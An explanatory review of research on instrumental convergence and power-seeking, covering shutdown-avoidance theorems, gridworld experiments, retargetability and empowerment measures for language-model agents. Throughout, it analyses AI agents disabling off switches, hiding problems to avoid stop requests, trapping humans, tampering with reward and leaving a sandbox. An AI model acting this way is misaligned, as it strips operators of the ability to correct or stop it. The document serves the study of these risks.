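This objection does not refute the theorem but shows that it applies only to agents with certain beliefs and goals. To predict that an agent will resist after a clear and urgent request, we also have to assume that it misunderstands the request or cares little about it. Thorstad thinks this assumption needs its own defence.

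However, an agent that respects requests to stop doesn't thereby have a reason to let people make them. If it dislikes disobeying but wants to carry on, it could hide a problem so that nobody asks it to stop. This can't happen in Thorstad's model, because the request comes before the agent's first move. The risk is smaller for an agent that treats requests as information, because a robot that wants to avoid collisions will usually want to hear about workers in the corridor.

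Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that treats its goal as settled, and sees no value in being corrected, does worse by its own standards if people can override it. But letting people override it can be the better choice for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, if its uncertainty is well judged and the people are reasonably rational.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

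Thornley's theorem doesn't apply if the agent has no preference between the pressed and unpressed outcomes. Thornley's proposal uses this exception and would give the agent preferences only between histories of the same length, so that it cares how well it uses its time but not how much time it gets.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in gridworlds where an agent collects coins before the game ends. In an example that Thorstad gives, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can step on a button that delays shutdown by three more. Cullen and colleagues trained agents with a reward that discourages them from repeatedly choosing games of the same length. They then measured two quantities:

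- Neutrality is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent brings about each possible length. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one to 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time.
- Usefulness compares the number of coins the agent collects in a game of a given length with the most it could expect to collect in that length. The final score averages these ratios over the lengths the agent chooses.

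The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Standard reinforcement learning agents often learn to press the button because a longer game gives them time to collect more coins. In these experiments, training removed this tendency, which the layout and the usual reward would otherwise produce.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up reward that the Usefulness metric doesn't count. Suppose that an agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An agent that always extends the game gets two coins. A neutral agent, which plays each game half the time, averages 1.5 but has the same Usefulness, because it plays both games perfectly. If the long game contained 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes,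 ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from ordinary usefulness. Some of the loss in ordinary usefulness is intentional, since an agent that is neutral about when it shuts down has to pass up coins it could get by delaying shutdown. But the agent would be just as neutral about a delay that its operators wanted, which would be a real drawback.

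### POWER in a maze with two agents

Edouard Harris and colleagues computed the POWER of every cell in several gridworlds instead of watching for shutdown avoidance. In a maze with one agent, POWER at γ = 0.01 is highest at junctions and lowest in dead ends. At γ = 0.99, it is concentrated in a few central cells from which the whole maze is easy to reach.

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) put two agents, representing a human and an AI system, in a 31-cell maze. They first computed the human's best policies while the AI moved at random. They then fixed these policies and computed the AI's best responses, reasoning that a powerful AI would learn much faster than a person. The two agents' rewards were independent, so neither had any built-in reason to help or harm the other.

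Harris and Suo compared the human's POWER with the AI's for each arrangement of the two agents. A negative correlation means that arrangements giving one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents can't share a cell, short-sighted agents both lose options by standing next to each other, which brings their interests slightly closer together. Far-sighted agents conflict more because the AI can trap the human in a dead end, and the AI's POWER is highest where it can do this. Harris and Suo noticed that signs of this option appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above 0.9.

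These results come closer to power over people than the off-switch environment does, but they depend heavily on how Harris and Suo assigned rewards. Each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moves, the human faces an entirely new set of rewards. If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could share a cell, neither agent's POWER would depend on where the other was, and the correlation would be zero. The human also can't adapt to the AI. Different assumptions could make the conflict weaker or stronger, as Harris and Suo found on a three-by-three grid, where the correlation was about −0.5 for independent rewards and rose to zero when the agents' rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

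Harris and Suo computed the conflict in these mazes from optimal policies. No agent learned by trial and error, and the mazes had no shutdown to avoid.

### Switching off real software

In most of these gridworlds, shutdown is one event with permanent consequences. Operators of real software can stop an agent in several ways, most of which do not end it permanently.

| What the operator does | What can happen next | Nearest equivalent in an MDP |
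| --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses the process | The same process resumes with its memory intact | A state that the agent leaves when somebody else decides |
| Ends the process and restarts it from saved notes | A new process continues with part of the old memory | A move to another ordinary state |
| Ends one of several copies | The other copies keep working | A change to one part of a larger state |
| Stops every copy but keeps the weights (the numbers that define the trained network) | Anyone with the weights can start the model again | A state with a possible exit |
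| Retrains the model | The model runs with different dispositions | None, because an MDP has one fixed reward function |
| Replaces it with a newer model | Another system takes over the task | Depends on whether the goal concerns the task or the agent |
| Deletes every copy of the weights | Nothing can resume | A terminal state |

The chance of a restart makes a large difference to a patient agent. Suppose that the agent earns nothing while it is off, and that at each step somebody switches it back on with probability r. If running again is worth V, then being off is worth

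γrV/(1 − γ(1 − r))

At γ = 0.99, the value of being off is 91% of V when r is 0.1, 50% when r is 0.01, and zero when r is 0. As γ approaches 1, this value approaches V for any positive r. An agent that maximizes its average reward therefore loses nothing from a pause that is certain to end, and Turner and colleagues' corollary about terminal states does not apply. Such an agent has less reason to resist the pause but more reason to care about who can restart it. At γ = 0.99, raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 almost doubles the value of being off.

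A terminal state with a fixed reward also leaves out what happens after the agent stops. Suppose a coding agent's goal is to make a website fast. The site keeps running after the agent is shut down, and if a newer model would make it faster, being replaced serves that goal better than staying on. Retraining, however, may remove the goal while leaving the agent running, so an agent that cares about the website's future could have more reason to resist retraining than shutdown.

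Part of the difficulty is that an MDP treats the agent and its environment as separate. Leike and colleagues note that a real agent is a program running on a computer that is part of the environment. In one of their gridworlds, a flask of whisky stands between the agent and a gold coin worth 50. Drinking the whisky earns 5, but afterwards 90% of the agent's moves are random. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, walking around the flask earns 44, while the direct path typically earns about 1. The Rainbow agent learned to drink the whisky because it valued the cell beyond the flask as if it could still walk straight to the coin. A variant that learned from the moves it actually made avoided the flask.

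The whisky changes a single number in the agent's program, and the modeller can add that number to the state. A coding agent may be able to change any part of the software that runs it. A state that includes the whole program and its memory determines what the agent will do next, apart from any randomness. The 256 policies in the corridor described different things the agent could do, but only one of them matches the program in the state. To say what the agent could have done instead, the modeller has to imagine replacing the program with a different one and keeping everything else the same. It is unclear what should stay the same if other copies of the program exist, or if an operator has read its code and made plans based on it.

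### Avoiding shutdown and seeking power over people

Thorstad argues that even if a real agent reliably avoided shutdown, this would not show that it seeks power over people, and he accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity needs a reason to think that agents will pursue goals that would have that effect if achieved. Evidence of shutdown avoidance bears on the later question of whether we could stop such an agent by switching it off.

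In the off-switch environment, A2C learned to disable the interruption tile, but this only gave it a safe path to the goal. The grid contained no people for it to control, and nothing beyond the goal was useful to it.

One way to close the gap is to point out that POWER measures how well an agent can achieve its goals, so an agent that seeks POWER seeks power. Thorstad replies that this kind of power is compatible with any goal, including benefiting humanity, drinking green tea and saving the whales.

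This is right about the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but an agent that blocks its off switch still takes away the power that the switch gave its operator. In the warehouse, humans lose no other control. Blocking the switch would matter much more if the switch were the operator's only way to prevent serious harm.

An agent can also reduce the chance that somebody uses a switch without blocking it. Clark lists four responses to human override: removing the people who can do it, complying with them, becoming indispensable to them, and influencing them. The best response for the agent depends on the drawbacks of each. A grid with one button and no people offers none of these responses, so it can't show which one an agent would choose.

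Agents can also take power from people without avoiding shutdown. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built gridworlds with more than one human and trained assistants to increase one person's "empowerment", a measure of how much control that person has over the environment. The assistants sometimes greatly reduced another person's influence.

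## Action spaces that are large, compositional or unbounded

Gridworld agents choose among a handful of moves, whereas a language model acts by writing text. If its vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens and its output is 1,000 tokens long, the number of texts it could write is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Most of these texts are gibberish that no computer could run, and many of the rest do the same thing as each other. A program that deletes a file still deletes it if we rename a variable or reword a comment. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of how many different things an agent can bring about.

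### Counting texts and counting results

Suppose a time limit will end a coding agent's process after its next message. One in a million possible messages cancels the limit, and the agent can then bring about any one of nine results. Every other message leaves the agent switched off, which is the tenth possible result. Whether the agent is likely to cancel the limit depends on what its goals are about and what it knows.

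| How the agent chooses its text | Chance that it cancels the limit |
| --- | --- |
| It writes at random | 0.0001% |
| It has a random goal about texts and picks its favourite text | 0.0001% |
| It has a random goal about results and knows what every text does | 90% |
| It has a random goal about results and can check 1,000 random texts | 0.09% |
| It has a random goal about results and can check a million random texts | 57% |

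The first two rows depend on the number of texts, and the third depends on the number of results. The last two depend on both, because the agent has to find the right text before its goal can make any difference. It has to check about 810,000 texts before it is more likely than not to cancel the limit.

Text also lets an agent build large actions out of small ones. Suppose each model output counts as one step and γ is 0.9. A result that takes a hundred separate commands then has about 0.003% of the value it would have immediately. If the agent can write a script and run it, the same result takes two steps and keeps 81% of its value. In a fully specified MDP, the script doesn't make any new results possible, but it lets the agent reach distant ones in fewer steps, which is useful for many goals.

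If the agent can keep writing forever, the number of possible texts is infinite. This matters little if the agent discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, everything after the first thousand steps makes up about 0.004% of the total weight, so with bounded rewards we can cut the model off there and lose almost nothing. But an agent that maximizes average reward over an infinite future gives the first thousand steps no weight, and the result about avoiding shutdown concerns this kind of agent.

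### Redirecting a decision procedure

Turner and Tadepalli generalized the shuffling argument so that it no longer requires an optimal agent or an MDP. They start with any procedure that takes a parameter θ and gives each set of outcomes a probability. The parameter could be a utility function, or the reward function that engineers use in a training run. The probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in set A is p(A | θ).

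The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single shuffle turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. As with the two rooms, every orbit then contains at least as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

The n-fold version uses n shuffles and has three conditions:

- Each shuffle turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B.
- The shuffled parameters are all ones that the procedure could actually receive.
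- Two different shuffles never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

The proof is a count. Suppose that m parameters in an orbit favour A. Each shuffle turns them into m different parameters that favour B, and by the third condition the n groups do not overlap. At least nm parameters therefore favour B. Leaving out ties, the share that favours A is at most

1/(n + 1)

In Pac-Man n is 2, which gives the familiar third.

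Turner and Tadepalli then show that many kinds of agent meet these conditions. An agent meets them if its choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, B contains n copies of A, and the swaps that produce the copies leave the full set of options unchanged. With Pac-Man's utilities of 10, 5 and 0, an agent that always picks the worst outcome survives under four of the six shufflings, as does one that always picks the best. A Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, also favours survival under four. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 favours survival under two shufflings and is as likely to survive as not under the other four.

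The definition of retargetability includes some agents that nobody can redirect. An agent that ignores its utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random counts as retargetable because it survives two-thirds of the time whatever θ is, while an agent that always dies does not count.

Language models fit the condition about expected utilities less well, because some texts are far more likely than others before any goal comes into play. Suppose a similar bias multiplies a Boltzmann-rational Pac-Man's odds of choosing death over each fruit by 400. Death is then more likely than fruit whenever its utility is 10 or 5. This happens in four of the six shufflings, so the majority has reversed. Turner and Tadepalli only conjecture a result for a related case, in which an agent draws at random from its best options and some options are more likely than others beforehand. The conjecture requires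 every option in B to be at least as likely beforehand as every option in A.

We could also treat a user's instruction as the parameter. A coding agent that will carry out any request is highly retargetable, which is much of what makes it useful. But an instruction may not move a model to every outcome that would satisfy it. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused. An answer in a chat is weak evidence about what an agent with tools would do. Still, if a model reliably refuses to bring about some outcomes whatever the instruction, it is more like the agent that always dies than the one that maximizes utility, at least for those outcomes.

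### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The player has five moves: up, down, left, right and jump. Rewards are rare, which makes the game hard for learning algorithms.

Suppose we look only at the first move, and each goal gives each of the five moves a different reward. We can swap the reward for going down with the reward for any of the other four moves, so at least four times as many goals favour one of those four as favour going down. The same holds for a simple learner that runs a hundred trials and then sticks with the best move it found. If it experiments on a fifth of its trials, the chance that it never tries a particular move is at most 0.6%.

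Now suppose the player dies unless it goes down. If goals are about moves, at least four times as many goals lead to death as to survival. If they are about where the player ends up, most favour going down, because the player can reach almost all the rest of the game only by making that move. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful, since people usually want an agent for the results it can produce.

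They next ask whether an agent will leave the first room if its goal assigns an arbitrary reward to the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens require leaving than do not, because the other rooms look different and offer more combinations of points and items. If n times as many screens require leaving as do not, at least n times as many goals favour leaving as favour staying. If n is 1,000, at most one goal in 1,001 favours staying, ignoring ties.

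Designers rarely reward individual screens, though. If the reward is a weighted sum of the items the player holds at the end, all screens with the same items have equal reward. The first room offers a key, and the rest of the level also offers a sword, a torch or an amulet. The guaranteed majority for leaving is then only three to one, however many screens there are.

Both results assume an agent that finds the best final screen. In practice, engineers choose a reward function and a training algorithm produces a policy, so Turner and Tadepalli apply their definition of retargetability to the whole training process. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, whatever the weights on the items. It never encounters the rewards in other rooms, so they can't affect what it learns, and it is not retargetable away from the first room.

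An algorithm that can explore three more rooms also finds a sword. Suppose a key is worth 5 and a sword 2, and the trained agent takes the key and stays where it is. If we swap the values, training should produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. (The player can carry both, so an agent that planned well would leave even before the swap, for a total of 7.) Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, to be even more retargetable, and they speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

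Only the options an agent can find and carry out matter for predicting its behaviour. DQN and Go-Explore have the same five moves in the same temple, so counting its screens gives the same majority for both. But only the algorithm that can reach those screens will behave as predicted from the count.

Turner and Tadepalli concluded from this in 2022 that reinforcement learning agents of the time let people switch them off because they could not learn behaviour as complicated as resisting, not because their goals gave them no reason to resist. On this view, harmless behaviour by a weak agent is little evidence that a stronger one will be harmless. Unlike DQN, a language model does not have to find a command by trial and error if it has read documentation for it.

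### Whether a larger world strengthens the tendency

Turner and Tadepalli proved a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. If shutdown is one option and staying on leads to 500 others, at most one goal in 501 strictly favours shutdown. With 5,000 others, the limit is one in 5,001. This suggests that an agent with internet access should have a far stronger tendency to stay on than an agent in a corridor.

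However, the proof requires exact copies, which large worlds often lack. Suppose that shutdown always works, but that an agent that stays on has a 10% chance of getting one of the 500 outcomes at random instead of the one it aims for. The theorem then no longer applies, as with Pac-Man's randomly moving ghost, and what happens to the tendency depends on the goals.

| Goals | Share favouring shutdown, perfect control | Share favouring shutdown, 10% failures |
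| --- | --- | --- |
| One outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| One outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 0% (nearly all tied) | 99.8% |

In the last row, being off satisfies nearly every goal, and staying on carries a tiny risk of the one bad outcome. The agent loses very little by staying on, but the count does not measure the size of that loss.

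For uniform goals, N outcomes and a failure rate of ε, the share that favours shutdown is

1 − (1 − ε)N/(N + 1) − ε/2

As N grows, this share approaches ε/2. Going from 500 outcomes to 5,000 lowers it only from 5.2% to 5.0%, whereas halving the failure rate roughly halves it. In a large world, the share therefore depends much more on how reliably the agent can control the world than on the world's size.

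Partial observation has a similar effect. An agent that can't tell which of two servers runs a website has to choose between commands that may each affect the wrong server, so all its options are mixtures of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli give the real world's partial observability as one motivation for their paper, and their main theorem does not assume a finite environment. But they say they "currently do not see how to apply that result" to partially observable MDPs with infinitely many states. A coding agent is close to that case, because it sees only some text, and most of what matters is in files, machines and people it has not observed.

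The tendency may persist in large worlds. In the middle row of the table, about 95% of goals still favour staying on, although the theorem doesn't apply and so doesn't guarantee ever larger majorities. The bottom row is a better reason for caution, because the majority reverses there while the number of options stays the same.

### Options that power does not rank

Tarsney offers a way to handle large action spaces without counting actions. Each strategy available to an agent produces a lottery, which is a list of probabilities for the final outcomes. Two text outputs with the same effects produce the same lottery, so rewordings of a command add nothing to the agent's power. The set of outcomes can be any finite size.

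The agent maximizes expected utility, and its goal is random in a weak sense. Shuffling the utilities does not change how likely a goal is, no range of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney distinguishes three degrees of instrumental convergence. It is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two options as the other, strict if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolute if the agent is almost certain to choose it. The degree depends on how the two sets of lotteries are related.

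| The more powerful option offers | Degree of convergence |
| --- | --- |
| Everything the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Everything the other offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | Absolute |
| A shuffled copy of what the other offers, and more | Weak |
| A shuffled copy, with room to improve on it in every direction | Strict |

In the third row, the extra lotteries may not change any agent's choice of direction. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is a shuffled copy of the lottery from going up, and the second is extra. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down. Only agents that would go down anyway prefer the extra lottery, so the two directions remain equally likely.

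Free information fits the framework well. An agent that reads a log file before acting can still do anything it could have done without reading it, so reading removes none of the lotteries available to the agent and may add others.

Most real choices involve a trade-off, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict them all. In the proof, an agent chooses between two abilities. With the first, it can rule out one outcome, and the others become equally likely. With the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are:

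| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection against the one thing it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants help getting the one thing it likes. Neither ability is simply more power than the other. A coding agent might face this choice between a reliable backup and permission to change a live server. The difference between the two kinds of agent also produced the opposite results in the top and bottom rows of the failure table.

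An agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a chance to gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries.

Suppose an agent's best outcome has utility 1, its worst has utility 0, and its present prospects have utility v. If an attempt to gain absolute power brings the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, the agent should try when p is greater than v. A 31% chance is enough if v is 0.3, but the agent needs a chance of more than 95% if v is 0.95, so an easily pleased agent will rarely take the risk. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless they are already well off or would have to give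 up a lot to make the attempt. It is much less informative about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and may rule out things they want, such as a quiet life.

Even absolute power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power will also seek to disempower others.

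### Measuring control through text

To calculate POWER, we need the best policy for every goal, which nobody can work out for a coding agent. Some recent work instead uses empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions tell us about what happens later. If two buttons lead to different rooms and an agent presses each half of the time, its choice carries one bit of information about where it ends up. If it chooses among a million texts that all have the same effect, its choice carries none. For an action a in state s and a later state s*, empowerment is the average of

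log₂ [P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s)]

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a way to estimate empowerment from records of what language-model agents do. Their method has to handle varied descriptions as well as actions, since "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are different strings for the same state. It converts texts into embeddings so that similar descriptions count as similar states. They tested it in a text version of a gridworld, where they could calculate the true values. When the descriptions were reworded, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for their method.

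Song and colleagues measured the control an agent actually exercises, not the most it could have. When they made the environments harder, by adding movable boxes to a small grid or disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agents' empowerment fell further below its theoretical maximum, and so did their rewards. More control was possible in the larger environments, but the agents used a smaller share of it. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Far more capable models have since appeared, so the gap is unlikely to be the same size in newer models.

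Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure can detect when an agent gains power. They changed a simulated shop's website so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. The average estimated empowerment was 0.27 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative on average, but the estimate can. The result shows that we can sometimes detect a gain in power without listing the dangerous actions in advance. It isn't evidence that the agent wanted access for its own sake, because it needed to log in to do its job.

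Two failures show how difficult this is in an open-ended setting. In a customer-service test, small models invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. Their actions therefore predicted what they would see next, so they scored higher than a larger model despite controlling nothing that mattered. In a web-browsing test, Qwen2.5-32B left the sandbox in 40% of its runs on one site and visited the real internet. Song and colleagues treat the resulting high score as misleading because the model was failing at its task, but it would be worth investigating for someone monitoring an agent for unwanted power.

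The measure also assigns zero empowerment to an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, because the action carries no information that the state does not already provide. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their agents many different tasks. But an agent that always disabled its off switch, whatever the task, would still score zero at the moment it did so.

An agent can also be trained to empower a person, preserving that person's options instead of its own. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this to coding assistants. The state is the program so far, the assistant's action is a string of any length, and the programmer accepts or rejects it before writing more. Calculating empowerment over all possible strings is impractical, so the paper uses predictability as a stand-in. A programmer who types predictable boilerplate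 is exercising little control, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

In practice, a language model estimates how likely each piece of a human-written program is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three, with a combined probability of 0.65, and leave the fourth to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

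Ellis and colleagues found a practical way to make an agent leave decisions to people when its actions are strings of text. But predictability measures how surprising a piece of text is, not how large its effects are. A command that deletes temporary files may be the most predictable line in a clean-up script, yet if run on the wrong machine, it could remove more of the programmer's options than any other line.

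## From optimal policies to agents that learn their goals

Turner and colleagues' theorems describe policies that earn the most reward possible under a given reward function. Training an agent also starts with a reward function, but it produces a neural network that did well enough in the situations it met. The network may fall far short of the optimal policy. It may pursue something that usually accompanied reward in training, or have no consistent goal across tasks. In any of these cases, we can't tell what the network will do from what the reward function favours.

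Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, even though it received correct feedback throughout training. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It came to pursue the keys themselves, so in levels with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then did the same in new environments and deforested them.

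### What reward does in training

In 2022 Turner argued that agents do not generally learn to pursue the reward they receive in training. He later wrote that his own paper on optimal policies had made the opposite mistake. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms in which a network assigns a probability to each action. In the simplest version, each action leads to an adjustment of the network:

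change in parameters = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

R is the reward that followed action a in state s, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. (Most current versions replace R with how much better the result was than expected.) The reward scales the update, but the formula doesn't require the network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

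Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot notice the rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no history of acting to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no particular reason to expect it to seize the button.

Some algorithms provably reach the optimal policy eventually, but the proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state, and a robot that did this would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that if such proofs applied to people, you would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a very rewarding drug just because it existed there.

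Turner has since become less confident about language models, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a model that puts reward above its task, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models much more often score well in unintended ways that leave the reward mechanism alone, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program.

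### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a broader objection in an online discussion with Turner, that the theory skipped over how an agent develops. Ngo thought that a highly intelligent planner without any goals would probably develop convergent instrumental goals if it were trained on a random reward function. But training often starts with a network whose parameters are random. Trained on a random reward function, such a network would probably get stuck early in some simple behaviour and never form anything like a goal.

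Ngo also doubted that optimal policies are worth studying. The optimal design for human reproductive success would presumably include being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, but we learn nothing from this about how people behave. In a small MDP, an optimal policy lists the right action for every state. Ngo compared it to a cheat sheet, which looks like skill in very simple cases but isn't. Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

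Turner replied that it is better to start with a simplified model and then ask which differences from reality matter. We can also rule out some behaviour without knowing exactly what an agent will do. For example, a beginner can predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov will not let himself be checkmated in two moves. If we can see that staying on serves most goals better than shutting down, a more intelligent agent should see it too.

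This reply works only if the agent has the kind of goal the theorems count and plans how to achieve it. Ngo answered that instrumental convergence concerns an agent's learned goals, which may be very different from reward functions. For example, training might readily produce agents that follow rules but rarely produce agents that plan for outcomes.

Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that not listening to him had been a serious error that made his own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are relevant to the utilities an agent represents internally. If an agent chooses between plans by predicting how many diamonds each will produce, the theorems may describe its incentives whatever reward function engineers used to train it. But we would first have to show that training produces agents of this kind.

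### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the power-seeking results to learned goals. They divide the states of a finite MDP into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in the visited states was optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these reward functions, which may differ from the one its designers used, and that each is equally likely.

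One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it has never visited. One action leads with certainty to a shutdown state, and the others lead elsewhere. Some of the states the agent can reach are recurrent, meaning that for each of them some policy is certain to bring the agent back. The simplest example is a state where the agent can stay. No reward is negative, and the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.

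The proof compares this single reward with repeated visits. If a policy reaches a recurrent state and keeps returning to it, the discounted number of visits is the average of

V = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × (1 if the agent is in that state at step t, and 0 otherwise)

If a state is one step away and the agent can stay there, V is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. Suppose the agent's goal gives a reward of 12 for shutdown and 1 for each step in this state. Shutting down is worth 12 and staying on is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 1 and staying on is worth 120.

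The swap works whenever V is greater than 1. A state that the agent reaches on the third step, and can then stay in, meets this condition if γ is above about 0.62. More distant states need a higher γ. If n recurrent states meet the condition, there are n different swaps. By the retargetability theorem, the agent then avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, not counting ties. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

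The actual share can be much higher, because it depends on how the model treats reward after shutdown. Suppose there are nine places one step away where the agent can stay, and that all rewards are independent and uniform. At γ = 0.9, these are the shares of goals that favour shutdown:

| Reward for shutdown | All rewards between 0 and 1 | All rewards between −1 and 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collected once | One in ten billion | 65% |
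| Collected at every step, as in Turner and colleagues' version | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing, because the agent loses the same total whatever it does. In the top row, it turns a near-certain preference for staying on into a preference for shutdown in most cases. With negative rewards and γ = 0.99, 96% of goals favour shutdown. The proof therefore depends heavily on the assumption that no reward is negative. That assumption fails for goals that include a penalty for each step, such as the penalty of 1 in the off-switch gridworld.

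### The assumptions and a language-model agent

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and say they would like future work to relax them. Krakovna also said in an online discussion that the result was about standard reinforcement learning and not intended for language models. Comparing the assumptions with a broadly trained language-model agent therefore shows how far the result extends, not whether it is correct.

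| Assumption | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- |
| The agent learns a goal equivalent to a reward function | Its aim may come from the prompt and change with the next one |
| Every training-compatible goal is equally likely | Its success on new tasks shows that training favours some goals over others |
| The numbers of states and actions are finite | True of any computer, but the list is far too long to write down |
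| No reward is negative | Its goal may include costs, such as wasted time or harm to a user |
| The discount rate is high | It may care only about the current task, which soon ends |
| The agent cannot get from the new situation to any training state | New tasks usually involve familiar tools, files and requests |

The definition of the goal set also requires the agent's behaviour in training to be optimal, which no large network achieves. If we apply it strictly to a chess program that blundered once in a training position, the set contains only goals for which the blunder was the best move, which excludes the goal of winning at chess. A looser definition could allow for mistakes, but we would have to specify how many and how serious.

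### Is every compatible goal equally likely?

Thorstad considers the second assumption implausible. In his example, which resembles the one about the old lady, you come across an unattended albino snake that is somebody's pet. Although you have never been in this situation, you would leave the snake alone, because you have learned what theft is and that it is wrong. But if every goal that fits your past behaviour were equally likely, each further option, such as using the snake to scare children, would make you less likely to walk away.

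Thorstad argues that trained models generalize in a similar way. They learn to represent features such as snakes, theft and danger, so a model that won't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Likewise, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may recognize a new one. Equal weights are a problem when there are infinitely many reward functions, so he suggests limiting and rounding the possible rewards to get a finite set.

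A uniform draw from the functions that fit the training data can badly mispredict what a network learns, as addition shows. There are 100 million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. A function drawn at random from all those that correctly answer 992 training problems would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. Yet networks trained on 992 problems learned to solve new ones. Turner, who calls the counting arguments in two of his own papers irrelevant, uses this example against similar arguments about AI systems that deceive their developers.

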